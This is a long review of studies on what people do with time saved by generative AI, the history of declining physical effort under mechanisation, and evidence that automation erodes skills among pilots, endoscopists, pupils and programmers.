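Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and reported how AI had changed the weekly time each took. They also estimated their current output, with their output before AI set at 100.

People who had used AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8 percent of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including non-users, the average saving was 1.4 percent. About half of the users saved almost nothing, a few saved more than 20 percent, and some took longer than before. Problem-solving and data analysis sped up the most, taking 11.8 percent less time, while dealing with customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer.

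People who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008, close to zero). The share of the working day that users spent on breaks and idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the saved time as leisure on the job, because many have a fixed amount to get done and little reason to do more. Users who saved more time also said their job satisfaction had improved more.

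That conclusion is a little too strong. In a 40-hour week, 1.3 percentage points is about half an hour, so the extra slack accounts for roughly a third of the time saved. The rest may have gone into other tasks or shorter days.

The near-zero correlation is also hard to interpret. Suppose AI makes two clerks 10 percent faster. One does the same work as before and rests, so she reports saving time but not producing more. The other uses the time to do more of the same work, so he reports the reverse. Their answers alone would give a negative correlation, though both became more productive. If other workers gained on both counts, the overall correlation could be close to zero even if many people were producing more. The answers are also all people's own estimates, from a single survey, of how their work has changed.

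### New tasks in Denmark

Danish workers gave a very different account. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could easily affect, including teachers, accountants and software developers. In late 2024, 85 percent of chatbot users said they had moved the time they saved to other job tasks, and about 30 percent said they spent more time on the task the chatbot had sped up. Fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), estimated the average time saving at 3 percent, close to the Korean figure.

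Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly pay and hours. They compared people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two years later, pay and hours had changed by about the same amount in both groups. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week, and the result was the same for daily users.

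AI created some of the new work. Among users whose employers encouraged chatbots or provided tools or training, about one in six had taken on new tasks. Of the new tasks related to AI, 35 percent involved checking its output or making sure its use followed the rules. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent had extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring students' use of it.

The Danish payroll records are the best evidence on hours because they don't depend on memory, but they probably miss idle time during the day and unpaid work in the evening. Survey respondents may also be reluctant to admit that they spend saved time resting. The Korean survey measured this indirectly, by asking for total hours at work and then for hours actually worked, so it may have detected idle time that the Danish survey missed.

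Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aspects of work that payroll records don't capture, spending eight months observing and interviewing employees at an American technology company with 200 staff. According to Laura Counts, who described the study for the university, employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked into more hours of the day, often without being asked. The technology news site ITPro reports that the company offered AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Employees extended their own work because AI made them feel capable of more. The study covered only one company, in an industry unusually keen on AI, and did not measure how many hours the change added.

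### More leisure on home computers

We might expect people to keep more of the time they save at home than at work, because nobody assigns extra tasks to a person who finishes their tax return early. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied this in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, using data from Comscore, which logs households' web browsing in exchange for benefits such as free software. The data cover home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024, and the main estimates use 42,886 of those households. A language model classified about 160,000 websites as productive (such as search engines, shops and job boards), leisure (such as social media and games) or mixed.

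Comparing households that use ChatGPT with those that don't would be misleading. Someone who loses their job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but ChatGPT didn't cause the extra job-hunting. Economists deal with this by finding an instrument, something that makes people more likely to adopt ChatGPT but doesn't otherwise affect how they spend their time.

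Blank and colleagues measured each household's exposure to ChatGPT from its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A language model listed five typical activities for each website and judged how many of them ChatGPT could help with. A household's exposure is the share of its browsing time spent on sites where the model counted at least four, such as Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet and the job site Indeed. Households with higher exposure had more use for a chatbot when one appeared.

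Households whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between households, were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing also grew by about 4 percent more between 2022 and 2024. If ChatGPT is the only reason for that difference, the small number of extra adopters must account for all of it, so the effect on each one must be large. The calculation divides one effect of exposure by the other:

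effect of adopting ChatGPT = 0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

Exposure raised the logarithm of leisure browsing by 0.029 and the chance of using ChatGPT by 0.019. Dividing the first effect by the second gives a rise of about 1.5 in the logarithm, or 150 log points, which means about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT, did not change. The share of adopters' browsing time spent on games rose by about 10 percentage points, and the share spent on search sites fell by 18.

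In the half-hour periods when households visited ChatGPT, they spent 80 percent of their browsing time on productive sites and 8 percent on leisure sites, so they did not seem to be using it for entertainment. Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT roughly doubled the efficiency of productive tasks at home, with a preferred range of 76 to 176 percent for the gain, and that households spent the freed time on leisure. They adapted the model that Aguiar and colleagues used to study young men and video games.

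The direction of this result is believable. More exposed households browsed no differently from others in the year before ChatGPT's release, and the gap opened mostly in 2024, when ChatGPT use grew quickly. But there are good reasons to doubt the effect's size. The standard errors are consistent with anything from about 10 percent more leisure browsing to 18 times as much. Only 16 percent of households had opened ChatGPT on a home computer by late 2024, and it took up roughly 2.5 percent of their browsing time. The estimate also counts people who used ChatGPT only on their phones as non-users. If high exposure led many people to use it that way, the calculation divides by too small a number and exaggerates the effect.

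The explanation also has a gap, because people spent as much time on productive browsing as before, which suggests that ChatGPT didn't free time from it. Total browsing rose to about 3.5 times its earlier level, so the extra leisure must have come from time Comscore didn't record, such as time spent on phones, watching television, sleeping or with other people. Replacing an hour of television with an hour of laptop games would not make anyone more passive.

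### Longer days in exposed jobs

Time diaries cover the whole day, including the parts that browsing data miss. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses American Time Use Survey diaries from 2004 to 2023, covering 124,385 people aged 16 to 65. It excludes the technology industry to study workers who use AI rather than those who build it.

The diaries don't record whether someone uses AI, so Jiang and colleagues instead used each occupation's exposure, meaning how many of its tasks ChatGPT could help people do better. They then compared how hours changed between 2022 and 2023 in more and less exposed occupations. For example, if hours rose by two a week in highly exposed jobs and fell by one in the rest, they would attribute the three-hour difference to ChatGPT.

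They found that after ChatGPT's release, moving from an occupation at the 25th percentile of exposure to one at the 75th meant 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. The average person in the sample worked 35 hours, so the extra work is a rise of nearly 11 percent.

Jiang and colleagues also measured exposure over the full 20 years by having a language model compare job descriptions with about 9,000 influential AI patents. By this measure, the same gap in exposure meant 2.25 more hours of work a week. The increase was about half as large when they compared each occupation with itself over time. People mostly lost leisure away from screens, such as socialising, relaxing and travelling. Screen time hardly changed, so it became a larger share of the remaining leisure.

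Jiang and colleagues tested three explanations for longer hours. Hours and wages both rose more in occupations where AI helps workers instead of replacing them, which suggests that an hour of work had become more valuable. After the pandemic moved office staff home in 2020, hours rose more in jobs that employers could supervise with AI. Hours also rose more where workers had few employers to choose from, and where companies faced strong competition and had to pass their gains on to customers. Workers in those cases gained little of the extra income that would have encouraged them to take time off.

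The estimate of 3.75 hours is probably too high. It is larger than the effect of two decades of earlier AI, and it appeared within a year, when many exposed workers had not yet started using chatbots. Each year's diaries come from different people, so small changes in who answered could shift the estimate. So could anything else that changed office work between 2022 and 2023, because jobs exposed to ChatGPT are mostly office jobs.

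### How the findings fit together

| Study | People and period | What the researchers measured | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and Oh | South Korean workers, 2025 | workers' own estimates of time and output | partly slack at work |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in 11 occupations, to 2024 | survey answers and official records of hours | other job tasks, with total hours unchanged |
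| Blank and colleagues | American households, 2022 and 2024 | browsing on home computers | leisure browsing |
| Jiang and colleagues | American workers, 2022 and 2023 | time diaries, compared by occupation | longer work, less leisure away from screens |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different parts of the day. An office worker who finishes a report early and spends half an hour reading the news will probably record the whole morning as work in a time diary. The Korean survey would count that half hour as slack, and Danish payroll records would not show it. People can also work longer days and browse more at home if they give up evenings out but keep their screen time, which is roughly what the American diaries show.

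The results also differ in who keeps the saved time. Households keep all of it. Employees can keep some if their targets stay the same and their manager doesn't know how quickly they now work. When managers or customers raise their expectations, the saved time goes to them, and workers may end up working longer than before.

These differences don't fully explain the gap between the two results. Danish chatbot users worked within 2 percent of the hours of similar non-users, while the American estimate is a rise of almost 11 percent for a large difference in exposure to AI. Denmark may differ from the United States, but the Danish study deserves more weight because it identifies who used AI and follows the same people over time.

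The home browsing study comes closest to supporting the fear of passivity, since adopters added leisure and spent none of the extra time on study or other productive sites. At work, most of the evidence shows people filling the saved time with more tasks. The savings are still so small that neither result is much of a guide to what people would do with an extra ten or twenty hours a week.

### When AI agents do whole tasks

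All four studies describe people who mostly used chatbots one question at a time. Since then, companies have adopted AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that work at OpenAI increasingly consisted of delegating tasks. It suggests that jobs may come to involve directing agents, monitoring them and combining their results. OpenAI's staff had unusually easy access to these tools, so the findings are closer to a preview than a description of typical work.

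The most detailed evidence on hours comes from a software company that set out to double its output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally checks before the company accepts it.

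The company nearly reached its target in April 2026. By then, AI had written about 90 percent of the proposed changes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and estimated what would have happened without it from developers who never adopted it. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and kept rising as they used it more.

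The developers worked slightly more rather than getting shorter weeks. They were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal working hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the rise in output, so AI accounts for most of it.

Some of the added work was reviewing. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, so the company had software review them too. Within months, software was reviewing more changes than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not reverse or repair changes more often than before, which suggests that the lighter checking did no obvious damage.

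Other evidence from late 2026 is thinner. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort. *The goal can't simply be AI usage* (Moore, 2026) describes ActivTrak monitoring data in which AI users had workdays up to 90 minutes longer. In contrast, *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle, Fortune) describes a Zoom survey in which workers got back about 30 minutes a day and spent some of it on errands and exercise. Neither figure shows what AI caused. Busy people may be more likely to use AI, and both companies have workplace software to sell.

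The early studies are probably still a fair guide to who keeps the saved time, because that depends more on employers, targets and bargaining power than on the software. Their estimates of how much time AI saves are out of date, at least for heavy users. They found savings of 3 or 4 percent with tools that needed a person at every step, while nearly one in ten American workers now reports saving a full day a week.

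The Danish pattern of new tasks filling the time AI freed is also less likely to last. Many of those tasks involved checking AI's work, and the software company has already handed much of its checking to machines. Agents that write, test and review code could spare programmers the extra work, as pipes spared families from carrying the extra water. The company's developers stayed busy partly because their managers wanted twice as much code. None of these studies covers an employer that already had as much output as it could use.

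## What happened to bodies when machines took over physical work

AI agents have only recently begun to do whole tasks for programmers, so nobody can yet measure how decades of this would affect people's abilities. But machines took over most heavy labour in rich countries generations ago, and researchers have since measured the results in calories, grip strength and body weight. If people lose abilities they no longer need, the loss should appear in these measurements.

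### Less effort at work and at home

Church, Thomas and colleagues (2011), in *Trends over 5 Decades in U.S. Occupation-Related Physical Activity*, estimated how much less energy Americans spend at work than they did in 1960. They combined government counts of jobs in each industry with published ratings of how strenuous the work is. The ratings are in METs (metabolic equivalents), which are multiples of the energy a person uses at rest. Office work rates 1.5, shop work 2 and factory work 3. One MET is about one calorie per hour for each kilogram of body weight, so:

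calories burned at work in a day = hours worked × METs × body weight in kilograms

A man who weighs 76.9 kilograms, the average for American men in the early 1960s, burns about 1,850 calories in eight hours of factory work and about 920 in eight hours at a desk.

The share of private-sector jobs requiring at least moderate physical effort (3 METs or more) fell from 48 percent in 1960 to 20 percent in 2008. On average, men burned about 140 fewer calories per working day and women 124 fewer. This drop is much smaller than the difference between factory work and desk work, because most jobs did not change category and many of the new ones were in shops, hospitals and restaurants, where people stand and walk.

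Church and colleagues gave each industry the same physical activity rating in every year. This counts factory workers in 2008 as working just as hard as those in 1960, even if machines had taken over the lifting, so physical activity at work probably fell more than they estimated. Machines did not cause all of the fall, because some factory work also moved abroad and Americans spent more of their growing incomes on services.

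Archer, Shook and colleagues (2013), in *45-Year Trends in Women’s Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure*, did a similar calculation for housework, using about 50,000 time diaries from American women aged 19 to 64. Between 1965 and 2010, the women's weekly time on cooking, washing up, cleaning and laundry fell from 25.7 hours to 13.3. They burned about 1,860 fewer calories a week on these chores, with a fall of about 2,520 for women without jobs and 920 for women with them. These figures leave out the effort of the paid work that replaced some of the chores.

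### How much of the effort exercise replaced

In the same diaries, women's exercise rose from 1.1 hours a week to 2.3. The extra exercise burned about 460 calories a week, a quarter of what they had stopped burning on housework. All of the increase came by the 1980s, after which exercise fell slightly and levelled off while housework kept shrinking. Time spent on television and computers rose from 8.3 hours a week to 16.5.

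Exercise replaced a much smaller share of the lost activity once paid work is included. *Time use and physical activity* (Ng and Popkin, 2012) combines time-use surveys with MET ratings to estimate adults' activity in several countries. It measures activity in MET-hours, so an hour of work at 3 METs counts as three. The table groups work, housework and travel, and compares the fall in their total with the rise in exercise.

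| Country and period | Work, housework and travel (MET-hours a week) | Exercise and other active leisure (MET-hours a week) | Share of the loss that exercise replaced | Sedentary leisure (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1965–2009 | 229 → 148 | 6 → 12 | 7 percent | 26 → 38 |
| United Kingdom, 1961–2005 | 208 → 158 | 9 → 15 | 12 percent | 28 → 42 |
| China, 1991–2009 | 397 → 208 | 2 → 5 | 1 percent | 15 → 20 |

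Exercise roughly doubled in all three countries, but it started from almost nothing. The Chinese survey did not cover exercise until 1997, so the 1991 figure is projected back from later years.

The method also exaggerates the loss somewhat. Ng and Popkin count an hour of sitting at a desk as 1.5 MET-hours but leave out an hour of sitting on a sofa. If someone replaces an hour of desk work with an hour of television, their measured activity falls even though their body does much the same thing. Counting sedentary leisure at the desk rate would raise the share that Americans replaced to about 9 percent.

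People with more education and higher pay exercise more. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey for 2025, Americans aged 25 and over with a degree averaged 23 minutes of sport and exercise a day, compared with 13 for those who had not gone beyond high school, although the graduates had about an hour less leisure a day. Full-time workers in the top quarter of earners averaged 22 minutes, compared with 13 in the bottom quarter. On any given day, about three quarters of Americans did no sport or exercise.

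Some of this gap may be harmless, since someone who has carried boxes all day needs the gym less. But few people seem to get enough exercise to replace what work once required. Church and colleagues calculated that meeting the official American target, 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week, would have made up for the lost effort at work. About one in four Americans said they met it, but when researchers measured people's activity with motion sensors, only one in 20 did.

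Between 1982 and 2012, the share of Finnish men who were very active in their free time rose from 21 to 33 percent, and the share of Finnish women rose from 12 to 27 percent, according to earlier research summarised in *Time trends in physical activity in the Tromsø study*. In Brazil, exercise increased mainly among the youngest and most educated people between 2006 and 2012, while walking and cycling for transport fell in every group (*Time trends of physical activity and television viewing time in Brazil*). Retired Swedes became more active on average during the 2000s, but the proportion who were inactive did not change (*Time change in the distribution of physical activity and its correlates*).

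Thailand is a partial exception. *Physical activity, sedentary behaviour, and sleep in the Thai population* reports that Thais replaced more than 40 minutes of daily activity with sitting between 2009 and 2015, a shift that was most worrying among people with higher degrees. Education may encourage people to exercise, but it also leads them to desk jobs.

### Strength and fitness across generations

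Less physical effort should make people less fit, and on some measures it has. *Temporal Trends in the Cardiorespiratory Fitness of 2,525,827 Adults* (Lamoureux, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2018) combined tests from eight countries between 1967 and 2016 and found that adults' heart and lung capacity had fallen by 7.7 percent. Lamoureux's 2018 thesis on the same data found that the decline had sped up over time and was larger among men and people under 40.

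Part of that decline may be due to weight gain, because researchers usually measure this kind of fitness as the oxygen a person can use per minute for each kilogram of body weight. In *Trends in physical fitness among Canadian adults, 2007 to 2017*, men's average fell from 39.5 to 36.7 millilitres. An 80-kilogram man's score would fall by the same amount if he gained six kilograms, with no change in his heart or lungs. Lamoureux also found that fitness fell most in countries where obesity rose most, which fits this explanation.

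Grip strength does not have this problem, but the evidence on it is more mixed. *Temporal trends in the handgrip strength of 2,592,714 adults from 14 countries* (Dufner, Fitzgerald and Lang, 2020) found little consistent change before 2000. After 2000, grip strength fell in nine of the 12 countries with data, by between 0.6 and 6.3 percent per decade. In Shanghai it fell slightly between 2000 and 2020, and the fall was 2.8 times larger for men than for women (*Handgrip Strength has Declined Among Adults, Particularly Males, from Shanghai Since 2000*). Korean adults' grip weakened until 2018 but had recovered somewhat by 2022 (*Secular trends in grip strength among Korean adults according to socioeconomic factors*).

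Average grip strength among 9- to 17-year-olds rose by about 19 percent between 1967 and 2017, according to tests of more than two million children, mostly in rich countries. Children also got bigger over those decades, which probably explains some of the gain.

If the move away from manual jobs had directly weakened people, adults' grip strength should have declined steadily from the 1960s. The decline came later, which suggests that other causes matter too, although there are few measurements from before 2000. Dufner and colleagues also found no significant link between countries' trends in grip strength and their trends in health or economic conditions. Machines probably made adults somewhat less fit, but the evidence doesn't show a collapse in strength.

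### Did less effort make people heavier?

Church and colleagues thought the decline in physical effort at work explained much of Americans' weight gain. They used a model in which men gain 0.09 kilograms for each daily calorie they stop burning. By their estimate, the average man burned 142 fewer calories per working day in 2003–06 than in the early 1960s, so the model predicted that men's weight would rise from 76.9 to 89.7 kilograms. Men aged 40 to 50 actually weighed 91.8 kilograms on average.

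A close match like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything else that changed steadily over those decades, such as how much people ate, could produce a similar curve. The model also overestimated women's weight between 1971 and 1994. Four of its researchers later worked with Archer on the housework study, which concluded that no available model could reliably estimate weight gain from the decline in housework.

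To find out whether people who move less burn fewer calories overall, researchers can have people drink water that contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, then track how quickly each leaves the body. McGrosky, Luke and colleagues (2025), in *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum*, used such measurements for 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from hunter-gatherers to office workers. People in richer countries burned more calories in total because they were bigger, but about 6 percent fewer after adjusting for body size. This accounted for only about a tenth of the extra body fat in richer countries. The Hadza, who hunt and gather for food in East Africa, burned about as much energy for their size as Americans and Norwegians did.

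McGrosky and colleagues conclude that diet matters far more than energy use in explaining body fat. In the 25 populations with data on processed food, people had more body fat where more of their food was heavily processed. But the researchers did not measure everything people ate, and mostly inferred the importance of diet from what energy use could not explain.

Speakman, de Jong and Sinha (2023), in *Total daily energy expenditure has declined over the past three decades*, analyzed measurements of Americans and Europeans taken since the early 1980s. After adjusting for age and body composition, they found that daily energy spent on activity rose by about 240 calories for men and about 100 for women over 30 years. People still burned less in total because their bodies used less energy at rest, and nobody is sure why.

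Speakman and colleagues suggest that exercise may have more than made up for easier jobs. The time-use diaries don't support this well, since American women's exercise stopped growing in the 1980s. The participants may also have been unusually active, because none of the original studies was designed to track a whole population. And the measurements began after much of the move away from manual work had happened.

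Even so, measured calories are better evidence than calories estimated from job titles, so diet probably explains most of the weight gain. Recent American surveys are consistent with this. Between 2011 and 2021, the share of adults with obesity rose from 27.4 to 33.0 percent, while the share who reported being physically inactive showed no clear trend, according to *Comparative analysis of temporal trends of obesity and physical inactivity*. But in its summary of McGrosky's research, Duke University says the findings are no reason to promote exercise less.

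### What people gained

Over the same period, people came to live much longer. Machines were only part of the reason, since vaccines, antibiotics and clean water also saved many lives. *The Right to Move*, a paper on physical activity throughout life, reports that longer lives at first came with better health but that chronic illness has since increased. Still, any harm from easier work was too small to cancel these gains.

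Heavy work also damages bodies. Mining and logging are among the most dangerous jobs, and Church and colleagues found that they employ a much smaller share of Americans than in 1960, so fewer people risk being crushed or maimed at work. The European retirement research also suggests that heavy work is harmful, since people in physically demanding jobs improved mentally as soon as they retired.

Nearly everyone who left heavy work automatically gained relief from its physical strain. Staying fit afterwards took deliberate effort, and people with more education and money put in more of it.

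### Would minds follow bodies?

If mental ability followed the same course, most people would do less difficult thinking once their jobs stopped requiring it, and a well-educated minority would keep doing it by choice. Reading already shows a similar split. In 2025, Americans aged 25 and over read for an average of 23 minutes a day if they had a college degree, 11 if they had only a high-school diploma and 5 if they had no diploma.

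Minds may do better than bodies did. Ordinary leisure, such as talking, arguing, playing games and following the news, uses the mind more than the muscles. Many people also enjoy these activities, while few enjoy chores like scrubbing floors.

Mental skills also differ from physical fitness in less encouraging ways. The body responds to almost any kind of effort, so running can replace some of the benefit of digging. Mental skills are probably more specific, so doing crosswords would do little to keep an accountant able to spot a false entry. An unfit adult can also regain a good deal of strength in a few months with weights, but professional judgement takes years to build and usually requires an experienced teacher. People notice when they are out of breath on the stairs, but they may not notice that their judgement has got worse.

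When machines took over lifting and carrying, people could also move into jobs that relied on thinking, which were multiplying. If AI does most of that work too, it is unclear which human ability would be in demand next.

People who lift weights at a gym have no reason to have a machine do the lifting, because they are there for the exercise. Students practise thinking by writing essays, but they also have to hand the essays in, which gives them a reason to use a chatbot now that it can write them.

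## How skills fade when a machine does the task

A student who has a chatbot write an essay finishes sooner, so a time diary would show less homework. At work, people can lose practice without any change in their hours. A programmer may move from writing code to reviewing it, and a doctor whose screen highlights suspicious spots may get less practice finding them while seeing as many patients as before.

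For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Of those who used AI assistants, 82 percent said they spent less time writing code. More of their effort went into directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it. These are the engineers' own impressions, and only 95 people answered both surveys.

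*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use capture people learning new skills much less well than they capture people using skills they already have. Time diaries have the same limitation.

### A simple model of practice

The following formula is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate from data:

skill next year = skill now × (1 − decay rate) + learning rate × practice

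Suppose an experienced programmer has a skill level of 100 and forgets 10 percent of it each year. She writes code for 10 of her 40 working hours each week, and each weekly hour of coding adds one point over a year. She gains 10 points a year and loses 10, so she stays at 100.

Then an AI tool takes over half of her coding. She writes code for 5 hours a week and reviews the tool's code for the other 5, so she still works 40 hours. In the first year she loses 10 points and regains only 5, which leaves her at 95. Her skill keeps falling, more slowly each year, towards 50. The table also follows a beginner who starts from zero.

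| Years | Expert, 10 hours of practice | Expert, 5 hours | Beginner, 10 hours | Beginner, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 41 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 67 | 65 | 33 |

After ten years, all four people have worked the same hours. The expert who halved her practice is still slightly better than the beginner who practised fully throughout, and the beginner who practised half as much has half the skill of the one who practised fully.

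In the formula, skill also depends on how much each hour of practice teaches. If the AI's explanations doubled that amount, 5 hours would teach as much as 10 and nobody would lose any skill. Reviewing code may also count as some practice. Nobody knows the true decay and learning rates, which surely differ between skills, and people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. But the formula shows that experiments need to test whether AI reduces practice by more than it speeds up learning.

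### Control rooms and cockpits

The expert in the table forgets a skill that the beginner never learns. People can also lose the ability to tell when the machine is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge connected these three problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run automated industrial plants and aircraft.

Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, but they leave a person to watch it and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely control the process by hand get worse at it, yet they have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Watching is also hard, because people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. And if designers chose a computer because it weighs more information faster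 than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions in real time.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience. She recommended letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator where that was impossible.

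Airline pilots are the best-studied case. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who followed the flight closely while the automation was on kept these thinking skills better. However, in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots*, Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found a link between recent flying and how well pilots handled the aircraft by hand.

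In the model, different parts of one job can decay at different rates. In Casner's simulator, pilots' physical skills held up best, and the decline was in the skills they need to notice that the automation has gone wrong.

### Doctors before and after AI assistance

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined at random whether the doctor used the software, according to a summary by the American College of Gastroenterology (2025). The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before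 the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before they had the software and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that they found them in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI. That is about three percentage points higher than their later rate without AI, but about three points lower than their rate before they had the software. The lower rate could also mean that earlier trials overstated the software's benefit.

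The study was not a randomised test of AI's effect on skill, since everyone at these centres got the software at about the same time. Changes in patients or workloads over those months could also have contributed to the fall. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats such findings as a signal that needs further testing.

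A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations in the first phase, 39.5 percent in the second and 36.3 percent in the third. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no real change between the first and last phases. The rates for experienced doctors were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent.

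Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and the Norwegian team suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while examining others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the loss may be a habit of looking less carefully that wears off once the software is gone. But the Norwegian trial is not precise enough to rule out a lasting loss. Its results for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

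### Learners who skip the practice

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The trial had four 90-minute mathematics sessions across about 50 classrooms in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some with no AI.

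According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a test they took alone. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers solved 127 percent more practice problems than those without AI and did about as well on the test. Withholding the answers prevented the harm, but solving more practice problems did not lead to more learning.

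Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. They compared pupils before and after starting to use AI with pupils who never used it. After six months of use, homework scores were 18 percent higher and the time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to 45, but scores in monthly exams taken without AI were 20 percent lower. Entrance exam scores fell more slowly, by 24 percent for high school and 18 percent for university after about two years.

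About four in five AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest pupils without AI and still got high marks, which suggests that the AI was doing the homework. Users who spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little or nothing in exams, as the practice model predicts. In this case, unusually, records of homework time would have given some warning.

Pupils chose when to start using AI. A pupil losing interest in school might start using a chatbot and stop revising in the same month, and the comparison would attribute the whole drop in scores to the chatbot. The estimated loss is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations of the average exam score (about half that in a single subject), so it may include more than the effect of AI. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers adapted.

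Adults learning at work can skip practice in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python programming library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, puts the gap at 17 percentage points, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

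Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 percent |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35 percent |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24 percent |
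| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86 percent |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68 percent |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 percent |

The groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so keener programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, the people who had the assistant write everything finished only a few minutes sooner than those who asked about concepts.

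Some effects on unaided performance appear within 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with a chatbot that already had the answers. The chatbot was removed for the last three problems, and the people who had been using it solved 71 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for people who had never had it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

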